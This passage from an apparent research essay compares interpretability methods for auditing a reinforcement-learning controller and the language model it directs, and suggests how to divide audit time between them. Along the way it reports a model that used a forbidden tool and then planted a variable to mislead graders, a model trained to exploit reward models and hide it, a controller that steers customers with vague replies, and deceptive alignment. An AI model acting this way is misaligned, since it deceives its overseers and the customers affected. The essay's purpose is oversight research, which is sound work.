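Editing the channels also controlled the agent better than editing the directions that probes had found. Taufeeque and colleagues tried both methods in 10,000 game situations to make the agent take a different next action. For box movements, editing the channels succeeded 86.3 percent of the time and editing the probe directions 82.5 percent. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 percent. They conclude that probes find "a predictive, not causal representation", because a probe also gives weight to channels that merely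 correlate with the plan.

That conclusion is too strong in general, since the box probes did almost as well as the channels, and Bush and colleagues could redirect whole routes with their probes. But the low score for the agent's movements shows that a probe can predict well and still be a poor guide to what causes an action. The same may be true of the Thinker's role predictions in Werewolf.

Taufeeque and colleagues then explained how the network builds its plans. Some of its weights extend a route by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a route and erase it, and when two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but they used this account to get it to solve a level on a 40-by-40 board, by multiplying the route-extending weights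 by 1.4. This result makes their explanation more convincing than if it only fitted past behaviour.

The work was laborious, and 21 of the 96 channels still have no label. It was easier than it might have been because the network stores its plans square by square, in the same layout as the board. The retention controller's memory is not laid out this way, so a researcher would have to start with probes or some other search.

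*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) reports that in Sokoban, the best agent with memory used four layers and outperformed the best agent without memory, which used eight. Memory evidently lets a network spread its planning over several moves, so a controller with few layers could still plan.

### What a probe for plans would miss

A firm could try Bush and colleagues' method on the retention controller. It could train a probe to predict whether the controller will choose a vague draft the next time the customer asks about prices. The firm's logs would supply the labels, as the recorded games did for Sokoban. If a probe on the controller's memory predicted the choice better than a probe on the customer data alone, the memory would contain information about the controller's later behaviour.

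But the probe might find nothing even if the controller had the habit. A Sokoban agent has to work out a new route for every puzzle, so the plan must exist somewhere in the network while it runs. The retention controller only has to recognise a price question when it arrives, so until then its memory may hold no trace of the habit.

In that case, changing the inputs would be more useful. The firm could take a real contact, replace the price question with a question about delivery, keep everything else as similar as possible, and see whether the controller changes its choice. Because the controller takes little compute to run, the firm could repeat this for every contact on file.

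Both tests require someone to suspect price questions and to define "vague". *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies an easier case, a small agent that has to infer a hidden rule from accepted and rejected moves. Unlike the firm, the experimenters know the rule and expect a simple strategy, so they can check whether a concept they find in the network is right.

### Concepts that have no name yet

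Schut and colleagues developed a way to search for concepts without naming them first. They applied it to AlphaZero, a chess system that learned by playing against itself. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. For a given position, the search produces a preferred line of play and others that AlphaZero rates as worse, and the method relies on the contrast between them.

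Their assumption is that some concept explains the preference, and that the network represents the concept as a direction $v$ in its activations. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations at step $t$ of the preferred line and $z_t^-$ those at the same step of a worse line. They look for

$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every step } t.$$

The constraint requires the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred line as in the other line at every step. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values in $v$, favours a direction that uses few activations. The inequality is reversed for concepts that AlphaZero avoids.

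Schut and colleagues first tested a simpler version of the method on concepts people had already labelled. In one late layer, the constraints held on 99 percent of new examples for concepts describing which pieces were on the board, and on 76 percent for a set of concepts from the chess program Stockfish. They also strengthened the vectors for some strategic themes and found that AlphaZero solved more puzzles on those themes, so the network used at least some of what the method found.

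The search for unnamed concepts produces many useless candidates, and two filters remove most of them. The first tests whether a concept can be taught. An earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the right moves in positions that illustrate the concept, is trained on some of these positions and tested on others. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. The second keeps a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games can reconstruct it better than patterns from human games can. It removed 27.1 percent of the rest, which left fewer than one in fifty of the original candidates.

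Four chess grandmasters then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each attempted 12 or 16 puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then attempted the same number of new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
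| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. The study had no control group that practised on unrelated puzzles, and the second set may have been easier than the first. The study also failed to teach one concept, which involved playing for space while behind in material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an example before studying but missed it in another example afterwards.

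Even when the grandmasters learned a concept, nobody defined it exactly. Schut and colleagues could say that one concept was related to gaining space and recapturing pieces, and the players' comments helped to explain particular moves. This suggests that overseers could test their understanding of a policy without having to describe it. Staff at the firm could study examples of the retention controller's choices and then try to predict new ones. If their predictions improved, they would have learned something about the controller. The rejected drafts could provide the contrasts, although the firm would have to estimate how customers would have replied to them.

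Being able to predict a controller's choices doesn't make them acceptable. Winning games provides an independent standard for judging AlphaZero's moves. A customer service expert who disagreed with the controller, however, could not find out who was right by checking which customers renewed, because misleading a customer may increase renewals.

Other researchers build the concepts into the policy from the start. *Prism* (2026) describes a Go-playing policy that assigns every position to one of a set of learned concepts before it chooses a move. When the experimenters replaced the assigned concept with another, the move changed in 69.4 percent of 2,500 trials. To measure each concept's importance, they disabled it by making the policy play at random whenever that concept was active. Disabling the most common concept, active in 33.0 percent of positions, reduced the win rate by 9.4 percentage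 points. Disabling another, active in only 15.4 percent of positions, reduced it by 48.2 points, so an overseer cannot judge a concept's importance by its frequency alone.

However, a large effect does not confirm a concept's label. In *Escaping Local Views* (2026), a team of learned policies won every game of a simulated battle until the researchers fixed one of three concepts at an extreme value. The team then won 0 to 10 percent of games at one extreme and 30 to 70 percent at the other. Both changes reduced wins, so the result shows that the policies depend on these concepts, but not what the concepts mean. To investigate meaning, the researchers compared concepts with events in the game. One concept that they had linked to a particular enemy grew weaker as that enemy moved away and dropped sharply when the enemy died.

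### Copying the policy into a decision tree

Researchers can train a readable model to imitate a network instead of looking for concepts inside it. The usual choice is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs that ends in an action. They record what the network does in many situations and fit the tree to these records, a process called distillation.

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled networks for standard control tasks into trees with up to 1,024 endpoints, or leaves. The table shows the average reward for four of the tasks:

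| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 488 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 149 | 233 |
| Running with a two-legged simulated cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walking on two legs | 3,917 | 1,815 |

On the harder tasks, the tree earned about half as much reward as the network. On the landing task it did better than the network, which may be useful to an engineer but also means the tree is not a faithful copy.

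A tree with 1,024 leaves is hard to read, so Ringer and Tokic tried several ways to prune it. Their own method removes the branches that the policy visits least, runs the smaller tree, and restores the branches if the reward falls too far. In a version of the landing task with continuous controls, the full tree earned 90 percent of the network's reward and a tree with 32 leaves earned 78 percent. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that the number of leaves is an imperfect measure of readability, and they did not test the trees on human readers.

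This kind of pruning can hinder oversight because it would remove the branch for a rare behaviour that contributes little to the reward. The resulting description could explain the controller's ordinary behaviour clearly but omit the behaviour the overseer most needed to see.

A decision tree can match a policy's choices closely and still miss a rare preference. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) reports that, for simulated drones that send each other messages, the trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9 percent of the time. In the earlier example, the retention controller's preference for vague drafts appears only with price questions and affects its choice in about 1.5 percent of contacts. A tree could leave out that preference completely and still match the controller about 98.5 percent of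 the time. A firm should therefore measure accuracy separately for the situations it is worried about.

Much of the accuracy of Farooq and Iqbal's trees depended on the features they were given. With only the raw observations, the trees matched the networks 78.2 percent of the time. The rest of the improvement came from features the researchers had designed, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of neighbours within range. A tree for the retention controller could use vagueness only if someone had supplied a measure of it, so people using distillation still have to guess the right concepts.

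A tree can be useful even when it is too large for a person to follow. Farooq and Iqbal's trees had about 1,800 decision points each, but software could calculate how likely the drones were to break a stated rule. The trees met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five safety limits, with an estimated collision probability of 0.3 percent against a limit of 1 percent. Because these calculations apply only to the trees, Farooq and Iqbal also ran the original networks in simulation, and the safety results differed by less than 0.6 percentage points. The calculations assumed a model of how the other drones behave. A firm would need a similar model of its customers, which would be much harder to build.

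Developers can also train a readable program instead of a neural network. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) does this for scheduling problems, using programs that branch on concepts people understand. Deeper programs perform better but are harder to read, so the researchers capped the depth at four levels. They then had ChatGPT-4.1 explain one program in prose. A language model can do this because the program, unlike a vector of activations, is already readable.

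### A known reward and an unknown goal

A firm that trained its own controller knows the reward but may still be wrong about what the controller learned to pursue. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was the only source of reward and was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

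The reward was not faulty, but during training the agents earned the same amount for going right as for going to the coin, so it could not favour one over the other. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents became much better at going to the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere.

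*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that when situations that separate the two goals are rare enough, ordinary training can still accept a policy with the wrong goal, because its average reward is close to the best possible. Suppose that always replying vaguely drives away one customer in 200 whom a clear reply would have kept. This lowers the renewal rate by half a percentage point. With 10,000 customers and a renewal rate of 75 percent, the standard error is about 0.4 points, so the firm would struggle to notice the loss.

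The critic may not help either. Langosco and colleagues ran the critic on 950 images from different parts of levels in CoinRun, where the reward was for the coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the wall at the end permeable. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was next to the wall, so an agent seeking the highest estimates would have stopped there. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right.

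In the customer example, even if the critic predicts renewals accurately, the controller may not be trying to achieve them. To find out, the firm needs situations in which the possible goals lead to different choices. In the earlier calculation, vague drafts made another price question less likely at the next contact. The controller might have learned to prevent price questions because doing so usually went along with renewal. The firm could simulate customers who stop asking about prices because they are about to cancel. A controller that picks drafts for their effect on renewal should treat these customers differently from contented customers who don't ask about prices, provided that its inputs distinguish the two, while one that has learned to prevent price questions would treat them alike.

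Such a test can rule out some goals but usually leaves others possible. Langosco and colleagues first had to determine whether their agent's goal was to go right or to reach a wall, and they used a permeable wall to distinguish the two. The test also cannot show the firm whether renewal was a good thing to reward.

It is also possible that the controller has no goal in a useful sense, only a collection of habits. Langosco and colleagues use a formal test for this. They compare how well two kinds of explanation account for a sequence of actions $\tau$:

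$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The left-hand formula averages over possible goals $R$, and the right-hand one averages over fixed rules $d$ that map situations to actions. The weights $\eta$ represent how plausible each goal or rule was before the behaviour was observed. If $p_{\text{agent}}$ is larger, a goal explains the behaviour better than a fixed rule does, which is what goal-directedness means.

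The researchers tried this test in a small maze. One policy kept going to where the target had been during training, and the test gave a 99.99 percent probability that it was pursuing a goal, although the goal was wrong. Another policy had memorised a route and got stuck when it started somewhere new, and the test gave a 6.7 percent probability that it was pursuing a goal. The researchers could list every square in the maze as a possible goal, but they acknowledge that in larger settings it is hard to choose a sensible list and the calculation soon becomes impractical.

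Looking inside the network can add evidence about goals. The Sokoban agent that Taufeeque and colleagues studied lost 0.1 points for every move in training, but its route channels do not record length. It prefers short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and it tends to take the first route that connects. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two routes. This preference for early connection over short length is harmless in Sokoban, but nobody could have learned of it from the reward.

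### Which model a controller chooses and which one matters

Few researchers have applied these methods to controllers that direct language models. *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration* (Ghosh, Nath and colleagues, 2026) presents the most relevant example, INFORM, a set of tests for a small network that decides which of ten language models should work on a problem and in what order. The ten are copies of three models of similar size, mostly with different amounts of randomness in their output. A frozen language network turns the first 30 tokens from each model into vectors, which the controller takes as input. The controller's inputs therefore come from language training, as in TRINITY, although its output is a set of probabilities.

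INFORM separates two things that a log of choices would mix up. One is how often the controller passes work to a model. The other is how strongly the model's text affects the controller's decision, which Ghosh and colleagues measure with a gradient:

$$\mathcal{I}(E_i) = \big\lVert \nabla_{h_i} \log P(E_i \mid x) \big\rVert_2.$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector for model $E_i$'s text, and $P(E_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the controller chooses that model for problem $x$. A large value means a slight change in the text would noticeably change this probability, while a value near zero means the controller would choose the model about as often whatever the model wrote.

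The two measures agreed only loosely. Ghosh and colleagues compared the two rankings of the models on three benchmarks at five points in training. The rank correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.65, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and only one of the 15 was statistically significant. With ten models, a correlation has to be about 0.65 to reach significance, so the data are compatible with a moderate relationship. Even so, it is unsafe to assume that the model a controller uses most is the one that most affects its decisions.

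Ghosh and colleagues then removed either the model with the highest gradient score or the one that received the most work, and measured how much the controller's pattern of handing over work changed. Larger numbers mean a bigger change:

| Benchmark | Model with highest gradient score removed | Most-used model removed |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 2.37 | 1.40 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.38 | 0.11 |
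| HumanEval (programming) | 0.30 | 0.81 |

On the mathematics benchmark, the gradient identified the more important model by a wide margin. The programming result was the opposite, and the difference in general knowledge could easily be due to chance. Each comparison covers only five points in training, so none of these results is firm. The gradient is best treated as a second source of evidence that can disagree with the log, and removing models can check both.

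Neither measure shows which model gives the best answers. A model can strongly affect the controller because the controller responds to a superficial feature of the model's text. Ghosh and colleagues found signs of this when they shuffled the sentences of a legal question so that it no longer made sense. The controller still confidently chose a model, apparently because words such as "plaintiff" remained.

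The same measurement could help with the retention controller. Without first defining vagueness, the firm could calculate how sensitive each choice was to different parts of the input. It might find that the wording of a draft hardly matters on most days but matters a great deal after a price question. This would only show the firm where to look, though, and because the gradient measures the effect of small changes to the input, it could miss a rule that takes effect only after a large one.

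Ghosh and colleagues trained their controller partly to imitate the preferences of a larger language model, and they have not tested INFORM on controllers trained entirely by reinforcement learning. Computing the gradient requires the controller's weights, but not those of the language models it directs. Sakana AI could therefore run this analysis on Fugu, even for the closed models in its pool, but Fugu's customers could not.

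## How to divide interpretability work between the two layers

An audit team has to divide its limited time between the controller and the language model beneath it. It helps to find out first which layer the system's goal depends on. In the customer example, this is the controller, because the reward reached only that layer. The answer is less obvious when developers have trained both layers, or when the language model comes from a supplier that trained it using its own rewards.

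### A causal test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, since it would choose other prices if its customers reacted differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

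The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips on ice and goes the other way. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time. If someone started putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse had a chance to learn this, it would start choosing left.

To turn the idea into a procedure, Kenton and colleagues pair every variable $V$ with a mechanism $\tilde V$, which sets how $V$ depends on its causes. The mechanism of the mouse's choice is its decision rule. Experimenters change one mechanism at a time, hold the others fixed, and draw an arrow from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$ if changing $\tilde W$ also changes $\tilde V$. They call the arrow terminal if it passes two checks:

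- $\tilde V$ still responds to $\tilde W$ after they stop $W$ from affecting anything else.
- $\tilde V$ no longer responds to $\tilde W$ after they stop $V$ from affecting anything else.

If a variable's mechanism receives a terminal arrow, that variable is a decision. The agent values the variable at the other end of the arrow for its own sake. Getting the cheese passes both checks. The mouse's position fails the check on $W$, because the mouse stops adjusting to the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese.

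The firm could run this experiment in a simulator by changing the simulated customers so that vague replies drive them away, retraining the controller, and checking whether it now prefers clear drafts. If it does, an arrow runs from the mechanism of renewal to the choice of draft. The frozen executor would still write the same drafts when given the same correspondence, so no arrow would reach it.

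The retraining is essential because a frozen controller would probably keep choosing vague drafts while customers left. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a trained policy is usually an agent only when considered together with its training process. An auditor should therefore examine the controller's reward and training data as well as its weights. A language model can sometimes adapt without retraining because people can describe the change in its prompt. An executor with a goal in its prompt may therefore pass the test while running, even if the controller above it does not.

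The procedure has trouble separating layers that share a reward. When Kenton and colleagues applied it to a human and a robot with the same goal, it assigned all their decisions to one agent. It would probably do the same with a controller and an executor that a firm had trained together on renewals, so the auditor could not use it to choose which layer to examine.

A goal can also belong to a pair of components when neither has it alone. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, an actor chooses actions using a critic's predictions of the reward for each one. The procedure identifies both as agents, with the actor seeking high predictions and the critic seeking accurate ones. Neither aims directly at a high reward, but together they pursue it. Kenton and colleagues show that a diagram with only the critic as an agent leads to the false conclusion that the system is not trying to influence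 the reward. A diagram with fewer variables shows a single agent that is trying to influence it. Where an auditor locates the goal therefore depends partly on how they draw the diagram.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The causal test gives a yes or no answer. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. For a goal with utility $U$ and a policy $\pi$ that chooses among $n$ options at each step,

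$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \big(\log \pi_\beta(d_t \mid s_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\big)\Big], \qquad \pi_\beta(d \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q_\beta(s,d)\big).$$

Here $\pi_\beta$ is an imaginary policy that pursues $U$ with competence $\beta$, and $Q_\beta(s,d)$ is roughly the utility it can expect after decision $d$. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and when $\beta$ is large it almost always picks the best option. "Maximum entropy" means $\pi_\beta$ is the most random policy with its level of success, so this definition requires as few assumptions as possible beyond the goal.

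Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. The best prediction of its choice has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69. For the retention controller, with 40 choices among eight drafts, the maximum score is $40 \ln 8$, or about 83.

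The score is zero for any outcome the decisions cannot affect. It also doesn't measure direction, so a controller that reliably drove customers away would score as high as one that reliably kept them.

When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search over all the goals that depend on a chosen set of variables. For a system that follows instructions, those variables have to include the instruction. Suppose a controller tells an executor to get customers to phone half the time and to write the other half, and the executor always picks whichever of two messages will achieve this. If the auditor considers only what customers do, the executor scores zero, because it favours neither outcome overall. If the auditor also includes the instruction, the executor scores the maximum of 0.69 per message. An executor can therefore be strongly goal-directed without a fixed goal of its own.

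The experiments used a small grid in which an agent has to reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. When the target area was enlarged, the agent's score for the true reward fell, because reaching the target was easier and therefore weaker evidence of a goal. Its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because it headed for the nearest target squares as if they were its only goal. Similarly, if a firm's customers mostly renew anyway, the controller might score low for renewals and high for something narrower, such as preventing price questions.

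The measure needs an environment in which the auditor can run different policies, so the firm's logs would not be enough. MacDermott and colleagues tested it only on small problems and warn that it may be impractical for large ones. The result also depends on which variables the auditor chooses. Almost any consistent policy looks goal-directed towards its own outputs, so measuring an executor against the text it writes would reveal little.

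### Swapping the layers

An auditor can also locate the goal by replacing one layer and seeing whether the system's aim changes. Researchers did part of this when they paired the draft-choosing Werewolf policy with language models it had not trained with. But they measured win rates, which reflect skill as well as aim, and an auditor needs to separate the two.

A full swap test uses two versions of each layer. The firm keeps the original controller and trains a reference controller on a different reward, such as whether customers understood the price rise. It also finds a reference executor of similar ability from another supplier. It then runs all four combinations on the same simulated customers and records something that reflects the aim. The figures below are invented and give the share of price questions that receive a vague reply:

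| Controller | Executor | If the original executor was frozen | If the firm trained both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 55% | 55% |
| Reference | Original | 30% | 33% |
| Original | Reference | 52% | 32% |
| Reference | Reference | 29% | 30% |

Write $G_{CE}$ for these shares, with 1 for an original layer and 0 for a reference one. The average effect of each layer, and the interaction between them, are

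$$\Delta_C = \tfrac12\big[(G_{11}-G_{01})+(G_{10}-G_{00})\big], \qquad \Delta_E = \tfrac12\big[(G_{11}-G_{10})+(G_{01}-G_{00})\big],$$
$$I = (G_{11}-G_{01})-(G_{10}-G_{00}).$$

With the frozen executor, the controller's effect is 24 points, the executor's is 2 and the interaction is 2, so the preference for vagueness comes mostly from the controller. With joint training, the controller's effect is 12 points, the executor's is 13 and the interaction is 20. Replacing either layer removes nearly all of the preference, so it depends on the two original layers working together. An auditor who had swapped only the controller would have attributed the whole preference to it.

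A swap can mislead in other ways. The controller may choose badly among a new executor's drafts just because they are unfamiliar. Two language models trained on similar data may share a flaw, so swapping them would leave the flawed behaviour unchanged. The test also covers only the behaviour the auditor decided to measure. If the controller works by changing activations, its codes have meaning only inside one network, so a new executor would need a newly trained controller.

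### An illustrative split of 100 hours

The following model shows how the likely location of a fault and the quality of the tools affect the best use of time. Its numbers are invented. Suppose a system has one serious fault, with a 0.7 chance that it starts in the controller and a 0.2 chance that it starts in the executor. The remaining 0.1 is for faults of interaction, which neither search would find. If a team spends $h$ hours on the layer that contains the fault, it finds it with probability $1 - e^{-h/\tau}$. Let $\tau$ be 100 hours for the controller and 25 for the executor, where the tools are better. With $h$ hours on the controller and the rest on the executor, the chance of finding the fault is

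$$F(h) = 0.7\big(1-e^{-h/100}\big) + 0.2\big(1-e^{-(100-h)/25}\big).$$

The best split is the one at which another hour would be worth the same in either layer:

$$\frac{0.7}{100}\,e^{-h/100} = \frac{0.2}{25}\,e^{-(100-h)/25} \quad\Rightarrow\quad h \approx 77.$$

| Hours on controller | Hours on executor | Chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 77 | 23 | 50% |
| 50 | 50 | 45% |
| 100 | 0 | 44% |
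| 0 | 100 | 20% |

Work should start with the executor, even though the controller gets most of the time. The first hour on the executor adds 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for the controller. After about three hours on the executor, another hour on either layer adds the same amount. From then on, four of every five hours should go to the controller, because searching the executor is faster and so runs out of likely faults sooner.

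Better tools for interpreting controllers would help more than small adjustments to the split. Doubling the speed of these tools would raise the chance of finding the fault from 50 to 67 percent and hardly change the best split. The same speedup for executor tools would raise the chance only to 55 percent.

Joint training changes how the hours should be divided, because the reward then shapes both layers. If each layer has a 0.4 chance of containing the fault, the best split between them is about 52 hours to 48. The remaining 0.2 is the chance of an interaction fault, which is large enough to justify a separate search. If checking the interface were as efficient as checking the executor, the best plan would be 32 hours on the controller, 43 on the executor and 25 on the interface. This plan would find 56 percent of faults, compared with 50 percent without the interface search. With a frozen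 executor, a similar search would warrant only about four hours and add almost nothing.

The model treats all faults as equally harmful and assumes that the team knows the probabilities. Swap tests can improve the team's estimates of these probabilities but won't make them precise.

### Reasons to favour the controller

The main reason is that the controller contains whatever the reward taught the system to pursue. Knowing the reward doesn't remove the need to examine the controller. Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, studied agents that play text-based adventure games by picking actions from a list. Agents trained for reward behaved less ethically than an agent that picked at random, and the specific harms were difficult to predict from the game and its objective. Like the retention controller, these agents choose among texts supplied to them, although people rather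 than a language model wrote the games.

A firm also has a practical reason to study its own controller. Many firms may rent the same language model, and its supplier can examine it once for all of them. But only the firm that trained a controller has its weights, reward and logs, so if that firm doesn't study it, probably nobody will.

Interpretability work on a frozen executor cannot make up for neglecting the controller. When the controller only chooses drafts or writes instructions, the executor's activations and chain of thought provide no evidence of the controller's goal beyond what the executor's inputs already show.

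### What executor tools can now do

Tools for language models are much more mature. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate activations directly into prose. Each autoencoder starts as two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a vector of activations $h$ and writes a passage $z$ about it. The other, the reconstructor $R$, sees only the passage and tries to recover the vector. Training rewards the verbalizer for passages that allow an accurate reconstruction, and the researchers report the share of variance explained:

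$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}.$$

Always guessing the average vector $\bar h$ would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. Anthropic's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. The objective doesn't require the passage to make sense to people, so the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary text summaries. Without that step, some runs produced garbled text even as the score rose.

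The passages have helped in audits. In a test of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The passages suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate analysis of the network supported this.

Another case shows why executors should be studied separately. Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, then added a variable stating that it had not used one. The passages described the variable as a way to mislead whoever graded the work, though the model had not written this anywhere. A controller that reads only the finished work could pass on this kind of deception without taking part in it.

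In a harder test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI auditors a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models and to hide that it did so. Auditors with an autoencoder could identify the cause of the model's odd habits without seeing the training data. Auditors with sparse autoencoders, an older tool that splits activations into a fixed list of features, did not do so reliably. But the result depended on the layer. The output of autoencoders trained two thirds of the way up the network mentioned some of the habits but not their cause.

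The passages also contain many false statements. They are more reliable about general themes than about details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a later study, reports that when autoencoders started out giving plausible explanations, the share of plausible explanations fell from 21 to 7.6 percent during training. This conflicts with Anthropic's finding that explanations became more informative, although the two groups measured different things. The later study also says its concerns apply only if its results hold at larger scale. For now, auditors should use the passages to form hypotheses and confirm them in some other way.

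Two other tools need fewer resources or are more targeted. Pan trained a copy of a language model to answer questions about another copy's activations, such as what persona it has adopted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built similar question-answering tools and found that rewording a question could shift accuracy by 10 points. They also point out that a direct question gives the tool something to guess from, which an unprompted passage does not. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved "lens" in *Circuits Updates*, a single linear map per layer that turns activations into a list of concepts. In their tests, it identified the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions, though they present the work as preliminary.

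Laboratories are putting more effort into practical tools of this kind. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that should produce results within 18 months, partly because models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

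Executors also contain most of the dangerous knowledge. A controller with 20,000 parameters is too small to contain instructions for breaking into a computer network, but the language model it uses might contain them. In the allocation model, if an executor fault would do twice as much harm as a controller fault, the best split moves from 77 hours on the controller and 23 on the executor to about 63 and 37.

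These methods do not transfer easily to controllers. A natural language autoencoder starts from a copy of the model it reads, and a copy of a controller that has never learned language cannot write.

### Faults that belong to neither layer

A team could examine both layers thoroughly and still miss a fault in how they work together. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), discusses this problem for single networks. Its concern is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing some other aim. No single neuron can be deceptive, so checking neurons one at a time would not rule out deception, which lies in how they interact. The researcher concludes that the parts of a safe analysis must be harmless individually and also unable to coordinate.

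Controllers and executors fail the second requirement almost by design, since training adapts the controller to the executor's usual behavior. Cicero's broken promise in the Edinburgh example was a similar fault, as each component did its job and England still ended up with a false belief. An auditor can look for such faults by checking what the controller received, what it passed to the executor, how the executor interpreted it, and whether the outcome matched what the system had told people.

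This is hardest when the interface consists of numbers. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that could be adapted. DiffusionGemma is a text diffusion model from Google that revises each block of text in up to 48 rounds. Each round passes the current words and a vector for each position to the next. The model's opaque serial depth is up to 608,016 if people cannot read the vectors (28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model) and 23,571 if they can (1.1 times).

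To find out, Engels and colleagues reduced the vectors to a few likely words per position, keeping only those with a probability above 3 percent. This did not lower the model's scores in mathematics, coding or science. Even in the earliest rounds, over 85 percent of the remaining words were close to words at or near the same position in the final text. Monitors did about as well with DiffusionGemma's written output as with Gemma 4's.

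Some reasoning still did not appear in the final text. In one task, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold".

A firm could run a similar test on a controller that changes activations. It would replace each change with the nearest version it can express in words, perhaps by passing the altered activations through a natural language autoencoder, and check whether the system still performs as well. If it does, the words capture most of what the controller needs to communicate. If performance falls, either the words leave out something the controller is sending or the translation is poor. The firm could check the translation separately on unaltered activations.

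The test might well go worse for a reward-trained controller than it did for DiffusionGemma. DiffusionGemma's vectors are weighted averages of the vectors for ordinary words, while the controller's codes have no such built-in link to words. Engels and colleagues warn that other designs, or a lot of training on outcomes, could make such vectors much harder to read.

### Recommended splits

The splits below assume a frozen executor. They are judgements based on the arguments above, and a team should revise them once it has run a swap test.

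| What the controller does | Controller | Interface | Executor | Use of the interface hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses a model | 70% | 20% | 10% | Run the models it did not choose on logged turns and compare results |
| Chooses a draft | 75% | 5% | 20% | Compare chosen and rejected drafts |
| Sends a structured intent | 50% | 30% | 20% | Compare intents with the facts, the messages and later actions |
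| Changes activations | 40% | 30% | 30% | Translate the changes into words and test what the translation loses |

The executor gets the least time when the controller chooses among models, because only the suppliers can look inside many of them. The case where the controller chooses among drafts is closest to the allocation model, and logs of rejected drafts make the interface easy to check. When the controller sends structured intents, each hour spent on the interface is unusually productive, because people can read both sides of the comparison. When the controller changes activations, its codes mean little until the team knows what they do to the executor, so the team has to study the two layers together.

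If the firm has trained both layers on the same reward, a better starting point for any of these interfaces is to devote roughly 30 percent of the interpretability work to the controller, 25 percent to the interface and 45 percent to the executor.

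## Training and interface choices that keep the controller open to oversight

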